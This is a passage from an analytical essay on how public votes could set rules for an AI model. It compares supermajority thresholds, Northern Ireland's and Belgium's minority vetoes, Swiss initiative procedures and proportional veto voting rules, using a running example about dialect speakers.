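The strongest evidence for supermajority thresholds is Proposition 8, which took away same-sex couples' right to marry in California in 2008 with 52.3% of the vote. A 55% threshold would have stopped it. Schwartzberg accepts that these couples had reason to object to the procedure, but still warns minorities against relying on supermajorities. Both points seem right, because a high threshold makes it harder to remove an existing right but also harder to establish a new one.

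Raising the threshold can even weaken a minority that was not asking for anything new. Suppose the 700 people in group A split into two factions of 350, each with its own plan for the assistant, and the 300 dialect speakers vote as a bloc. Under simple majority, any two of the three groups can pass a proposal, so both factions have a reason to offer the dialect speakers something. At two thirds, only the two factions can pass a proposal together, because one faction and the dialect speakers have just 650 votes. The dialect speakers lose their bargaining power and are still too few to block a proposal. At 75%, which takes 750 votes, no proposal can pass without them.

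A more general argument for simple majority is that a losing minority can look for new partners and overturn the decision later. Each increase in the threshold leaves fewer decisions it can overturn. If people did not know which group they would belong to or what the existing rules would be, they might reasonably care most about not getting stuck with a terrible outcome, in which case simple majority would be the safest choice.

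This argument works better for parliaments than for online consultations. Members of a parliament meet repeatedly and can trade support on one issue for support on another. A thousand strangers who vote once on a list of statements cannot make such trades, so an outvoted group has few ways to benefit from shifting majorities.

### When a rule fails, the model still behaves somehow

When Swiss voters reject an amendment, the existing constitution, which voters or their representatives once adopted, stays in force. When a proposed rule for an AI model fails, the model keeps its default behavior, which comes from its training data and from choices by the developer's staff. (OpenAI uses "defaults" differently, for written rules that users can override.) The public never voted on the model's default behavior, and even the developer may not have intended all of it.

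The model also cannot wait until people agree. If someone writes in dialect, it has to answer in some language, and without a rule it will probably use the one that training made most likely. Goodin and List stress that leaving a matter unsettled is itself a decision. They quote Rae, who invites doubters to find a way to postpone deciding whether abortion is legal that they could explain to a pregnant woman.

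Suppose 60% of participants think the assistant should reply in dialect to users who write in dialect, and the other 40% think it should not. If a rule needs two thirds to pass, neither position does, and the specification contains no rule on the question. The 40% then get what they voted for if the model already replies in the standard language, and the 60% do if it already replies in dialect. The votes are the same in both cases, so whoever trained the model has effectively settled the question.

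A higher threshold leaves more questions without a rule. If everyone supports either a rule or its opposite, a two-thirds threshold leaves the question open whenever support for the rule is between one third and two thirds. An 80% threshold leaves it open whenever support is between 20% and 80%. In the 2023 experiment, for example, statements favoring the common good and individual liberty both failed.

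The absence of a rule matters more because a developer can change the model's default behavior by retraining it. A supermajority threshold can help people block a rule, but if they block it because they like the model's current behavior, they have no guarantee that the next version will behave the same way.

### Putting the default to a vote

Organizers can at least tell voters what a no vote would leave in place. Before the ballot, they could test the model on a few hundred prompts in dialect, publish typical answers and list the current behavior as one of the options. They would need to repeat the test after each retraining.

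They could also let a simple majority choose the default behavior before the main vote. In the 60–40 case, the assistant would then answer in dialect. This is more democratic than keeping whatever default the training data produced, but it removes most of the minority's protection. If 785 people choose the standard language as the default, an 80% threshold no longer protects dialect speakers from the majority, and they would need 80% of the vote to change that default.

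A better arrangement would let a simple majority set the assistant's default behavior, which users could change, and require a supermajority for rules that bind even users who object. With a supermajority threshold of 80%, the language rule, which has 78.5% support, would become the default, but a dialect speaker could still switch it off.

This is close to what Goodin and List suggest for federal systems. If no option reaches the threshold at the top level, they would leave the question to lower levels, such as the member states of the European Union. For an AI model, the lower level could be a community, the organization that uses the model, or an individual user. Leaving the question to lower levels has the same limits as personal alignment and community models. It does not suit rules that protect third parties, and dialect speakers could still lose at the tax office.

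Goodin and List also suggest letting judges fill gaps by drawing conclusions from rules that did pass. Suppose more than two thirds of voters agree that the assistant should use the language each person understands best, and more than two thirds agree that for some people this is a dialect. More than one third must then accept both statements, and therefore the conclusion that the assistant should answer those people in dialect, so no two-thirds majority can oppose it. But a simple majority still could, and longer chains of reasoning need higher thresholds. An AI developer would also need someone to act as the judge, presumably its own staff or the model.

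### Lower thresholds for protecting than for restricting

The threshold can vary by proposal. For example, a rule that restricts a group could need 80%, while a rule that protects the group needs only a simple majority. In the running example, the standard-language rule would then fail with 78.5% and the proposal for replies in dialect would pass with 52%, a combination that no single threshold could produce.

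Goodin and List would require whoever wants the unequal treatment to justify it, which seems possible for some subjects. Schwartzberg allows that a bias may be warranted for a narrow set of civil and political rights. Gubman argues that lawmakers should take more care over more sensitive subjects, with ordinary laws needing the least and fundamental values the most. Organizers could apply the higher threshold only to rules that limit a group's access to the assistant or permit degrading treatment of that group.

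Someone would still have to decide which rules protect and which restrict. A ban on jokes about religion protects believers and restricts comedians. A rule against helping with scams restricts scammers, but that should not give them a veto. If the organizers classify proposals after they know how people will vote, they can decide the outcome, so they should publish the classification before then and let participants challenge it. They also need to set a high threshold for repealing protective rules, or a simple majority could remove them at the next vote.

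Several wordings with different thresholds can appear on the same ballot. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018), which describes a method for counting ranked ballots, includes a procedure for this. It first compares each wording with the status quo. A wording remains eligible only if more voters prefer it to the status quo than the reverse and it reaches any supermajority it needs. A restrictive wording could be eliminated at this stage while a protective one remained. The procedure still favors the status quo, which never has to reach a threshold.

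### Choosing between two complete texts

Organizers can prevent most gaps in the rules by asking participants to choose between two complete drafts. Each draft would have to settle every disputed question on a published list, including the language of replies. A simple majority would decide, so a 60–40 split would produce a rule, whereas a two-thirds requirement would leave the same split deadlocked.

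The drafters would have some reason to listen to minorities. In a close contest, 300 votes could decide the result, and a promise that the AI will reply in dialect to people who write in it would barely affect most other voters. A group that cares intensely about one rule could gain more from a vote on a package of rules than from a separate vote on each.

But this depends heavily on who writes the drafts. If both drafts require the standard language, the dialect speakers can only help choose between them, and they would need a way to rule out a draft before the final vote.

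## Vetoes in proportion to a group's size

A veto would let the dialect speakers rule out a draft directly. The organizers could give a veto to a named group, as Northern Ireland does for its two main communities, or let any group of participants exclude options in proportion to its size. Named vetoes are simpler, but Northern Ireland's experience is mostly a reason for caution.

### Northern Ireland's petition of concern

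The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 largely ended three decades of violence between unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want it to join the Republic of Ireland. Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly register as unionist, nationalist or other. If 30 of them sign a "petition of concern" against a proposal, a simple majority is no longer enough to pass it. According to BBC News' *Petitions of concern*, the proposal then needs 60% of the members voting, including at least 40% of the unionists and 40% of the nationalists. It also passes with a simple majority overall and a majority of each community. Members registered as "other" count toward the total, but no 40% requirement applies to them.

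A petition needs 30 signatures, a third of the Assembly's 90 members. Until 2017 the Assembly had 108 members, and the threshold was also 30. After the 2011 election the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) had 38 members and could petition alone. Sinn Féin, the largest nationalist party, had 29, one too few, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Additional info on petitions of concern*. Three Sinn Féin petitions failed during that term because the party could not get enough signatures.

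This procedure would not have protected the dialect speakers. Forcing the stricter vote would have taken a third of the thousand participants, or 334 people, which is more than everyone in group B. Even if they had forced it, the standard-language rule would still have passed, with 78.5% overall, 95% of group A and exactly 40% of group B. It would have failed if one dialect speaker had switched from yes to no.

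### What members used the veto for

Members used petitions of concern 115 times between 2011 and 2016, against 31 bills and motions, according to The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* (2016). The total overstates how widely they used them, because most targeted amendments to a few bills. The DUP alone opposed 47 amendments to one welfare bill. Its members signed 86 of the 115 petitions, and on 82 of those they needed no signatures from other parties.

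Many of the petitions had little to do with protecting unionists or nationalists. In November 2015 the Assembly voted 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, and a DUP petition blocked it. The Conversation's *How a majority vote for marriage equality in Northern Ireland was blocked* reports that Amnesty International called it ironic to use a safeguard for minorities against another minority. The UK parliament later changed the law. Members also used petitions to protect their colleagues. Five members were found to have broken the code of conduct between 2012 and 2016, and petitions spared three of them any penalty.

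The legal scholar Alex Schwartz told The Detail that the problem was what petitions were used for, more than how often they were used. He considered them appropriate for matters such as flags, culture and the legacy of the conflict, but not for ordinary policy disagreements. He also found that the veto had not paralyzed the Assembly. It had passed 86 laws since 2007, only 15 fewer than the Scottish Parliament, which has no such veto.

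Deb's *Judicialising the legislative process* (2021) points out that three political agreements proposed reforms, but only the latest led to a draft law. The Northern Ireland Office's *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2021) describe the changes, which became law in 2022. The 30 signatories must now come from at least two parties. After 14 days, 30 members, not necessarily the same ones, must confirm the petition. Members can no longer use petitions against penalties for misconduct or against the general principles of a bill.

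It is hard to tell how much the reform achieved. The DUP had already fallen to 28 seats in 2017, so it could no longer petition alone. Two government statements, *The Third Report on the Use of the Petition of Concern Mechanism* (Lewis, 2021) and *The Fourth Report on the Use of the Petition of Concern Mechanism* (Lewis, 2022), record no petitions between January 2021 and January 2022, before the new rules applied.

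Parties have since resumed using petitions. In January 2026 three unionist parties used one to defeat a motion on observer status in the European Parliament (agendaNi's *Unionists veto EU observer status motion*, 2026). In November the DUP tabled another against a Sinn Féin bill on education in Irish (Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 14/11/26*, 2026). At a seminar in December, Schwartz and Stephen Farry, a politician turned professor, concluded that the problem had eased but not gone away (Slugger O'Toole's *Has Northern Ireland’s community veto problem been solved?*, 2026).

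The Irish-language bill is an awkward case for any named veto. Culture is one of the subjects Schwartz thought suitable for a petition, so unionists can reasonably say they are using it as intended. But if they succeed, they will block a change that a linguistic minority wanted.

### A veto for any group that is large enough

In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed a veto that doesn't require naming specific groups. Participants rank the options, and any group that agrees on which are worst can exclude a share of the options proportional to its size. The options that no group can exclude form the proportional veto core.

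Suppose 100 voters rank ten wordings of the language rule, from "always answer in the standard language, even if the user asks for dialect" to "always answer in dialect if the user writes in it". Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, give Moulin's formula for how many of *m* options a united group of *x* out of *n* voters can exclude:

*x* × *m* ÷ *n* − 1, rounded up to a whole number

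For a group of 31, this is 31 × 10 ÷ 100 − 1 = 2.1, which rounds up to three. For a group of 30, it is two. "United" means all members rank the same wordings at the bottom, in any order, even if they disagree about the rest.

The formula gives each group slightly less than its full share so that the groups can't exclude every wording between them. If 30 people could exclude three wordings, groups of 30, 30 and 40 could exclude three, three and four, which is all ten. Under Moulin's formula they can exclude two, two and three, leaving three wordings.

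### Why one wording always survives

The guarantee also has to hold when groups overlap, which is easiest to see if voters use points to veto wordings. Suppose striking out a wording takes 1,000 points and each of the 100 voters has 99. Voters take turns putting all their points against the remaining wording they like least, with any left over going to the next worst. Together they have 9,900 points, and striking out all ten wordings would take 10,000, so at least one survives.

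These numbers also match the formula. A group of 31 has 3,069 points, enough to strike out three wordings, while a group of 30 has 2,970, enough for only two. If 31 people rank the same three wordings at the bottom, they put no points toward any other wording until those three are struck out. Other voters cannot save a wording, because they can only add points toward striking it out.

The survivor is therefore always in the core. More generally, a group can block a wording if all its members prefer the same large enough set of alternatives to it. For a group of 31, that set must contain at least seven of the ten wordings.

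Moulin's method treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and gives minorities a veto. Goodin and List proved that no rule for a yes-or-no vote can do all three without sometimes failing to produce a result. Moulin's method doesn't contradict their proof, because with only two options it works like a simple majority vote, and a group needs more than half the voters to exclude one.

Minorities therefore gain from this veto only if there are enough options. With two complete drafts, the 300 dialect speakers could not exclude either, but with four they could exclude one. The 50 participants who cannot comfortably read the standard language would need at least 21 wordings to exclude one. But neither the organizers nor an algorithm would have to identify them as a group first, which Chooi and colleagues emphasize as an advantage over Polis.

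### Three reasons to withhold consent

The proportional veto core can produce odd results because it only considers rankings. Suppose four people rank five wordings. Each person has a different least favorite among the first four, and all rank the fifth second to last. Each person can exclude one wording, so together they exclude the first four. The fifth wins, although nobody finds it acceptable and each of the others is acceptable to three of the four people.

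*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix such cases by asking people for two things: a ranking of the options and a list of those they find acceptable. The researchers then ask which options society should consent to. The answer can be all of them, some or none, and a later decision selects from whatever is left. They consider three reasons to withhold consent from an option:

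- Too few people approve of it.
- It comes at a disproportionate cost to a minority.
- A clearly better option is available.

The simplest way to apply the first reason is a threshold, such as approval by half the voters. Dong and colleagues prove that a rule is a threshold rule if and only if it meets four conditions. First, an option's result depends only on voters' approval of that option. Second, the result does not depend on who the voters are. Third, two options get the same result if every voter rates them the same. Fourth, an extra approval never hurts an option.

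In the proof, the first condition means that whether an option passes depends only on who approves it. If voters' identities don't count, only the number of approvals matters. Extra approvals never hurt, so there must be some number at which an option starts to pass. Because options are treated equally, that number is the same for all of them.

This result explains why a threshold protects minorities so crudely. Suppose 70 of 100 people approve each of two wordings. The 30 who reject one wording mildly dislike it for unrelated reasons, while the 30 who reject the other all consider it the worst option. A threshold rule treats both wordings the same. Any rule that distinguishes them has to give up one of the four conditions. The first condition is the obvious one to give up, because only a comparison with other options shows how strongly a group objects.

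For the second reason, Dong and colleagues adapt Moulin's idea into what they call the disapproval veto core. A group can block an option if every member prefers a large enough set of alternatives to it, as before, and no member finds it acceptable. People therefore cannot help veto an option they said was acceptable.

The researchers also require that a rule identify the group responsible for each exclusion. They prove that any such rule must exclude at least every option that the disapproval veto core excludes, provided it meets four more conditions. First, in a completely polarized electorate, a minority must be able to block its share of the worst options. Second, whether a group can block an option must depend only on its own members' ballots. Third, the group must keep its veto if a member comes to prefer more options to the blocked one. Fourth, it must keep its veto if a member comes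 to find more of the other options acceptable.

They use the Smith set, a standard tool for head-to-head comparisons, for the third reason. An option belongs to the set if it can reach every other option through a chain of wins or ties. In their version, a person who finds one option acceptable and another unacceptable counts as preferring the first. If at least one option is acceptable to everyone, the set contains only options that everyone accepts.

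### Weighting the veto by approval

The disapproval veto core still lets through the fifth wording that nobody accepts. Doubling everyone's veto would keep out options with less than half the voters' approval, but it would also double the power of every small group. Dong and colleagues propose to make a group's power depend on how many people approve of the option it wants to block. In this approval-weighted veto core, a group can block an option that none of its members accept if:

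group size ÷ number of people who approve of the option > 1 − share of options that every member prefers to it

If a group of *s* out of *n* voters objects and everyone else approves, the group's veto power is *s* ÷ (*n* − *s*). For a group of 30 out of 100 voters, this is 30 ÷ 70, or about 43%, so the group can exclude four of ten wordings instead of two. The table assumes the group is united and everyone outside it approves of all ten wordings.

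| Size of the group, out of 100 | Wordings excluded, disapproval veto core | Wordings excluded, approval-weighted core |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 30 | 2 | 4 |
| 31 | 3 | 4 |
| 40 | 3 | 6 |
| 49 | 4 | 9 |

The change does little for small groups but helps groups with close to half the voters a lot. If more people reject an option than accept it, the left side of the inequality is above 1, so those who reject it can block it even if they don't agree on an alternative. An option therefore can't pass with less than half the voters' approval.

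This method sometimes eliminates every option, as in the case with four people and five wordings, where the approval-weighted core is empty. Dong and colleagues accept this because a society may have good reason to consent to nothing. That outcome is less satisfactory for an AI model, which falls back on its default behavior when no rule passes. Organizers who adopted this method would need to decide beforehand what happens if every option fails.

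### Results on AI responses to ethical questions

Dong and colleagues tested these rules on 319 sets of four AI responses from CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which people ranked the responses to an ethical prompt and could mark any of them as unacceptable. With four options, a united group must make up more than a quarter of the voters to block a response under the disapproval veto core, and more than a fifth under the approval-weighted version if everyone else approves.

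| | Sets where the rule admitted a response that a minority could block | Sets where it admitted a response with under half approval |
|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | 50 | 0 |
| Disapproval veto core | 0 | 52 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 0 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the definitions of the rules, but the experiment was needed to find how often the simpler rules fail on real opinions, which is about one set in six. A simple approval threshold would therefore overlook a fair number of cohesive minorities, even with only four responses to choose from.

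The data probably understate people's objections, because marking a response as unacceptable was optional and any response left unmarked counted as approved. In 175 of the 319 sets, at least one response had no objections. A thousand participants would rarely be unanimous about anything contentious, so the third reason for withholding consent would have less effect in a large consultation than it did here.

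The disapproval veto core did much worse when there were more options. In 60 simulated decisions about which of 100 patients should have priority for a kidney, based on real survey answers, it always admitted at least one patient approved by fewer than half the voters. The least-approved patient it admitted typically had 8% approval. In 37 of the 60 decisions, the majority threshold admitted a patient whom a minority could have blocked.

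### When the number of possible texts is unlimited

A language model can write endless versions of a rule, so a group's veto can't be set by counting them. Chooi and colleagues extend the proportional veto core by weighting versions by how likely the model is to produce them. A group of 31% can then exclude its least favorite versions as long as these make up less than 31% of what the model writes.

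The exact core can be empty when the supply of texts is unlimited, because voters might find a better version of every text. The researchers therefore allow some slack, written ε. A group can block a text only if all its members prefer to it a set of texts with a combined probability above:

1 − (group's share of voters) + ε

With ε at 10%, a group of 31% has only the power that a group of 21% would have in the exact core. The smallest ε at which no group can block a text measures how badly the text treats some minority, and a value of zero means no group has a valid objection.

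In their method for finding an acceptable text, the organizers have the model write a batch of texts, then pick a voter at random and ask which one that person likes least. They remove it, pick another voter and continue until one text remains. The number of texts and questions grows with 1/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor, and does not depend on the number of voters. The researchers also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. The reason is the same as in opinion polling, where telling 51% from 49% takes about a hundred times as many interviews as telling 60% from 40%.

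For a slack of 10% and a 95% chance of success, a strict guarantee requires about 10,800 texts under their formula, and the first voter would have to find the worst of them all. Voters could compare two texts at a time, but the simple version of that procedure takes about 58 million comparisons. Organizers could not ask that of people in any public consultation, so they would have to let a model predict people's answers or settle for a weaker guarantee. About 30 texts would very probably include an acceptable one, but the hard part is identifying it.

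Much smaller samples did well in simulations. Chooi and colleagues had a language model play 100 invented Americans. On each of six political topics, the model wrote one statement per person and ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. The researchers then used several voting rules to choose a statement based on only 20 people's rankings of 20 statements. The table gives the average ε of the chosen statement, measured against all 100 people and statements.

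| Voting rule | Abortion | Average of the six topics |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption (always picks from the core of the sample) | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Borda count (points for each place in a ranking) | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Schulze | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Instant runoff | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Plurality (most first choices) | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| A statement chosen at random | 6.1% | 1.8% |

Plurality did worse than choosing at random, which is a concern for anyone who plans to count first choices among many drafts. The researchers also asked a language model to write a compromise, which worked fairly well for the mixed population. But when all the voters were conservatives and they told it only that the topic was abortion, its statement had an average ε of 28%, compared with 18% for a random statement and 0.1% for the veto rule. Giving the model descriptions of the voters lowered its average to 11%. A developer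 that uses its model to draft the compromise should probably still let people veto it.

### The criticism of the Schulze rule

The Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements meant to express a group's common ground, uses the Schulze rule to choose among its drafts. Chooi and colleagues object that this rule is inherently majoritarian and readily overrides a minority to satisfy a slight majority.

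Their example involves 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. The voters see no difference among the neutral ones, and a slight majority prefers the insult. The Schulze rule ignores duplicates by design, so it treats this as a choice between two options, and the insult wins. Under the proportional veto core, any group of more than 1% of voters can exclude the insult, because it makes up 1% of the statements.

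The simulations give this criticism only modest support. The Schulze rule's average ε was about ten times the veto rule's, but that was only half a percentage point, so on average it came very close to satisfying every group. The voters were also simulated by a language model, which may have made the conservatives more agreeable than real ones. A better argument against the Schulze rule is that it guarantees minorities nothing, so a group can still lose badly in a particular vote even if the average result is good.

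### What protection costs the majority

A stronger veto for minorities can leave most people with an option they like less. *k-ApprovalVeto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) analyzes a family of voting rules that lets organizers choose how strong to make this veto. Each voter first gives one point to each of their *k* favorite options, then gets *k* vetoes. Each veto removes one point from the voter's least favorite remaining option. If that option has no points left, the rule eliminates it and the veto moves to the voter's next least favorite. The options that remain at the end win.

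When *k* = 1, the rule mainly serves the majority. When *k* equals the number of options, the winner comes from the proportional veto core. For values in between, a group with more than 1/*k* of the voters can always exclude the option that all its members rank last.

To measure the cost, imagine each voter and each option as a point on a map, with distance standing for how much the voter dislikes the option. The rule's distortion is the highest possible ratio between the voters' total distance to the winner and their total distance to the best option. Kizilkaya and Kempe show that with *m* options it is 2 × (*k* + 1) − 1 for any *k* below *m*, and 2*m* − 1 when *k* equals *m*. For ten wordings:

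| *k* | Group that can exclude the wording it ranks last | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 50% | 3 |
| 2 | More than 50% | 5 |
| 4 | More than 25% | 9 |
| 5 | More than 20% | 11 |
| 10 | More than 10% | 19 |

A ratio of 3 is the best that any rule can guarantee without using chance. A ratio of 19 describes the worst case that anyone could construct and is a poor guide to a typical vote. The dialect speakers make up 30% of participants, so *k* = 4 would be enough for them to exclude the wording they all rank last.

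Kizilkaya and Kempe also looked at the worst-off voter, the person furthest from the result, and the guarantee for that voter is the same for every *k*. It seems odd that stronger vetoes for minorities don't improve it, and Kizilkaya and Kempe leave this as an open question.

### Power depends on who writes the options

Under all these rules, whoever writes the options can often decide the result. Suppose the 700 members of group A prefer any standard-language wording to any dialect wording, and the 300 dialect speakers prefer the reverse. With ten wordings, the proportional veto core lets group A exclude six and the dialect speakers two.

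| Standard-language wordings | Dialect wordings | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | Standard-language wordings only |
| 7 | 3 | Standard-language wordings only |
| 4 | 6 | Standard-language wordings only |
| 3 | 7 | One wording of each kind |
| 1 | 9 | Dialect wordings only |

An organizer who wanted the 300 to defeat the 700 could therefore write nine dialect wordings and one for the standard language. A group could do the same by submitting many near-copies of its own idea to an open call for proposals. The Schulze rule ignores exact duplicates to prevent this kind of manipulation, an advantage that Chooi and colleagues perhaps undervalue. They reply that this protection is brittle because it covers only versions that every voter ranks together.

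They agree that the source of the texts has to be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, or a model trained to be neutral. They also suggest the method from their simulations, which was to pick voters at random and generate a text from each one's point of view. This last method seems fairest, since no single author controls the mix of texts.

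It would give roughly seven standard-language wordings and three dialect ones in the example, and the standard language would still win. The dialect speakers could only strike out the two harshest versions, such as the one that refuses dialect even on request. That is a real gain, but much smaller than the word "veto" suggests. They would do better if some of the texts were compromises that group A could also accept, because they could use their vetoes to push the result toward those.

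### Voters who misstate their preferences

People may also vote strategically. Suppose one of the ten wordings tells the assistant to answer everyone in Latin. Everybody dislikes it, so each group can expect the others to veto it. The dialect speakers could pretend to like it and save their vetoes for the standard-language wordings. If group A reasons the same way, the Latin wording might survive.

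Marking options as unacceptable creates another temptation, which is to withhold approval. In the disapproval veto core and the approval-weighted version, voters can help to block only options they have not approved, so those who approve of nothing can help to block any option. In the approval-weighted version, withholding approval from an option also makes it easier for others to block.

Dong and colleagues assume that voters are honest and leave strategic voting to future research. Kizilkaya and Kempe note that Moulin studied strategic voting for a veto procedure of this kind. Veto power counts only what a group can exclude however everyone else votes, so other people's dishonest votes cannot take it away from a united group. But the group's members have to recognize that they are a group and agree on what to exclude, which is harder for strangers who fill in a survey alone than for a party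 in the Northern Ireland Assembly.

### Scattered objectors

A group gets its full veto only if its members object to the same things. The 215 opponents of the original language rule could exclude two of ten wordings if they all ranked the same two last. But suppose the 180 dialect speakers among them want replies in dialect, while the 35 members of group A want the assistant to ask each user. The two groups' rankings might then differ too much for a joint veto, and the 180 alone could exclude only one wording.

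Dong and colleagues intended this. They think a small but coherent group with strong shared objections deserves a veto, and that people who barely disapprove and agree on nothing else do not. This is reasonable when the objections are weak. But 30 people can each have a serious complaint about a different part of a rule, and these methods treat them much like 30 people with minor complaints. Dong and colleagues mention another approach, which lets voters block an option together even if they each prefer a different option to it. They found one version of that approach too strict for their purposes, because it excludes every option that is nobody's first choice.

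Participants would also have to rank many wordings of the same rule. In the 2023 experiment each person voted on about 38 statements, which is less work than ranking ten versions of four separate rules. Organizers could reserve the method for the few rules that divide people most. They would still have to choose among the wordings that survive the vetoes, and Chooi and colleagues suggest picking the one with the highest Borda count.

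The 50 participants who cannot comfortably read the standard language would be too few to exclude any of the ten wordings on their own. They would have to persuade other voters, and a single ballot leaves no time for that.

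## Delay, counter-proposals and repeated votes

A Swiss initiative campaign usually has several years to persuade people. Before the vote, the government comments on the initiative, parliament debates it, and its backers often bargain over a milder version. A small group can use that time to find allies. But a slow procedure also keeps a bad rule in force while its opponents wait for a vote on repealing it.

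### From the first signature to the vote

Once the Federal Chancellery has published an initiative's text, the backers collect signatures. After they submit these, the government must publish an opinion and parliament must recommend a yes or a no. Both get more time if they are working on a counter-proposal, an official alternative to the initiative.

The table shows legal limits and average durations. The limits come from *Faktenblatt Volksinitiative* (2025), a fact sheet by parliament's staff (Parlamentsdienste). The think tank Avenir Suisse calculated the averages in early 2015.

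| Stage | Legal limit | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting signatures | 18 months | Not given |
| Government's opinion | 12 months after submission, or 18 with a counter-proposal | Just under a year |
| Parliament's decision | 30 months after submission, or 42 with a counter-proposal | Up to 18 months after the opinion |
| Popular vote | 10 months after parliament's decision, or 16 in election years | About 7 months |

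The stages after submission take about three years on average, down from more than four in the 1980s and 1990s. If everyone used all the time allowed, an initiative could take 76 months from the start of signature collection. Parliament cannot change the text during this time.

In March 2000 the Swiss voted on an initiative that would have required popular initiatives to go to a vote within a year of submission. The federal government objected that the year would have to cover its opinion, debates in both chambers and preparations for the vote. It also thought that shorter deadlines introduced in 1997 had largely dealt with the delays. Hirter (2000) reports that 70% of voters and every canton rejected the initiative. The Swiss People's Party had recommended a yes, but a narrow majority of its sympathizers voted no.

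### Counter-proposals and withdrawals

Parliament can answer an initiative with a direct or an indirect counter-proposal. A direct counter-proposal is a rival constitutional amendment that appears on the same ballot. An indirect one is usually an ordinary law, which parliament can hold back until the backers withdraw their initiative or lose the vote.

Until 1987, voters could reject both the initiative and a direct counter-proposal but could approve only one. This split the votes of people who wanted change. Suppose the assistant always answers in the standard language, and 600 of the 1,000 participants want something better for dialect speakers. Of these, 350 prefer automatic replies in dialect and 250 prefer a setting that users can switch on, though all 600 would accept either. If each person can approve only one, the proposals get 35% and 25%, and both fail.

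Since 1987, voters have been able to approve both proposals and then answer a deciding question about which they prefer. In the example, both would pass with 60%. The 400 opponents can also answer the deciding question, and would presumably choose the setting because it changes less. The setting would then win by 650 to 350, and the dialect speakers would get the weaker reform rather than none.

The cantons also count in the deciding question. If one text wins more popular votes and the other more cantonal votes, officials add each text's two percentages, and the text with the higher sum wins. A text with 52% of the popular vote but 10 of the 23 cantonal votes would lose by 95.5 to 104.5.

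Many initiatives never get that far. Parliament dealt with 98 between 2007 and 2023, according to the statistics in the fact sheet.

| | Withdrawn | Rejected at the vote | Accepted at the vote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a counter-proposal | 20 | 9 | 8 | 37 |
| Without a counter-proposal | 8 | 50 | 3 | 61 |

More than half of the committees that received a counter-proposal withdrew their initiative, compared with about one in eight of the others. Parliament probably puts more effort into responding to initiatives that might win, so the counter-proposals may not explain the whole difference, but they are clearly a common reason to withdraw. *Bedingter Rückzug einer Volksinitiative im Fall eines indirekten Gegenvorschlages* (2009), a report by the upper house's Staatspolitische Kommission, says that committees withdraw more often because of a counter-proposal than for other reasons,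 such as a hopeless campaign.

A committee that withdraws its initiative in exchange for an ordinary law takes a risk, because others can force a referendum on that law and voters may reject it. Since 2010, committees have therefore been able to withdraw conditionally, so that the initiative still goes to a vote if the law is rejected. Inclusion Handicap, an umbrella group of disability organizations, explains this option in its guide to the current initiative on including people with disabilities.

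Groups that rarely win votes can gain a good deal this way. DeFacto's *Fluch oder Segen* finds that Swiss initiatives on women's equality since 1971 hardly ever passed but had considerable indirect effects. A counter-proposal is much less useful to a minority that wants to stop an initiative. In 2010, Swiss voters adopted the initiative on deporting foreign criminals and rejected parliament's milder alternative.

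### Belgium's alarm bell

Belgium lets a minority in parliament delay a bill. Members of its lower house belong to either a Dutch or a French language group, and the French group is smaller. Article 54 of the constitution, in the Constitute Project's *Belgium 1831 (rev. 2025)*, sets out the procedure, known as the alarm bell. Before the final vote, three quarters of a language group must sign a motion explaining why the bill could gravely damage relations between the communities.

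Parliament then suspends the bill and refers the motion to the cabinet, which has equal numbers of French-speaking and Dutch-speaking ministers, with the possible exception of the prime minister. The cabinet has 30 days to give a reasoned opinion. The house then votes on that opinion or on an amended bill. A group can use this procedure only once per bill, and never against budgets or laws that already need a special majority.

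After the 2010 election the French group had 62 of the 150 seats, so 47 signatures would have been enough. Three quarters is a demanding threshold, though. In the running example it would take 225 of the 300 dialect speakers, and only 180 oppose the standard-language rule. Belgium's small German-speaking minority has no language group of its own in the lower house, so it cannot use the alarm bell procedure.

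Cornet (2008) describes the alarm bell as mainly a deterrent. If the cabinet cannot agree, the government may fall, and French-speaking politicians were reluctant to risk that. In November 2007 Flemish members of a parliamentary committee voted to split Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde, an electoral district in which French speakers outside Brussels could vote for Brussels candidates. The French speakers responded with a different procedure that lets another of the country's parliaments suspend a bill by a three-quarters vote if it considers its interests at serious risk. The two parliaments then have 60 days to negotiate. After that, the Senate has 30 days to give an opinion, and a joint committee of the country's governments has another 30 to seek agreement.

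The joint committee's decision isn't binding, so the procedure guarantees only 120 days of delay. But when the first period ended in May 2008, a second French-speaking assembly started another the next day. Cornet expected that further assemblies could hold up the bill until after the elections of June 2009. French-speaking parties finally rang the alarm bell in April 2010, according to *Belgium Alarm bell sounded* (2010). By then the government had already fallen over the same dispute. Parliament split the district in 2012, in a larger deal that gave French speakers some concessions in return. They would probably have got less if the Flemish majority had been able to pass the bill in 2007.

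Belgium also has a separate alarm bell for ideological and philosophical minorities. In a 2020 case, the lower house had 60 days to decide but the Senate had no deadline, according to the Belgian Senate's *Toepassing van artikel 5 van de wet van 3 juli 1971*. The government has proposed abolishing this alarm bell, arguing on news.belgium.be that other legal guarantees now protect those minorities well enough.

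### Laws that take effect before the vote

Swiss laws usually take effect only after opponents have had a chance to force a referendum, but under Article 165 of the constitution, a majority of the members of each chamber can declare a law urgent and put it into force at once, for a limited period. If opponents then collect enough signatures for a referendum, the law lapses a year after parliament passed it unless voters approve it within that year. If the law has no basis in the constitution, the vote is automatic and approval also requires a majority of cantons.

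The COVID-19 Act, for example, came into force in September 2020. Voters approved it the following June, with about 60% in favor.

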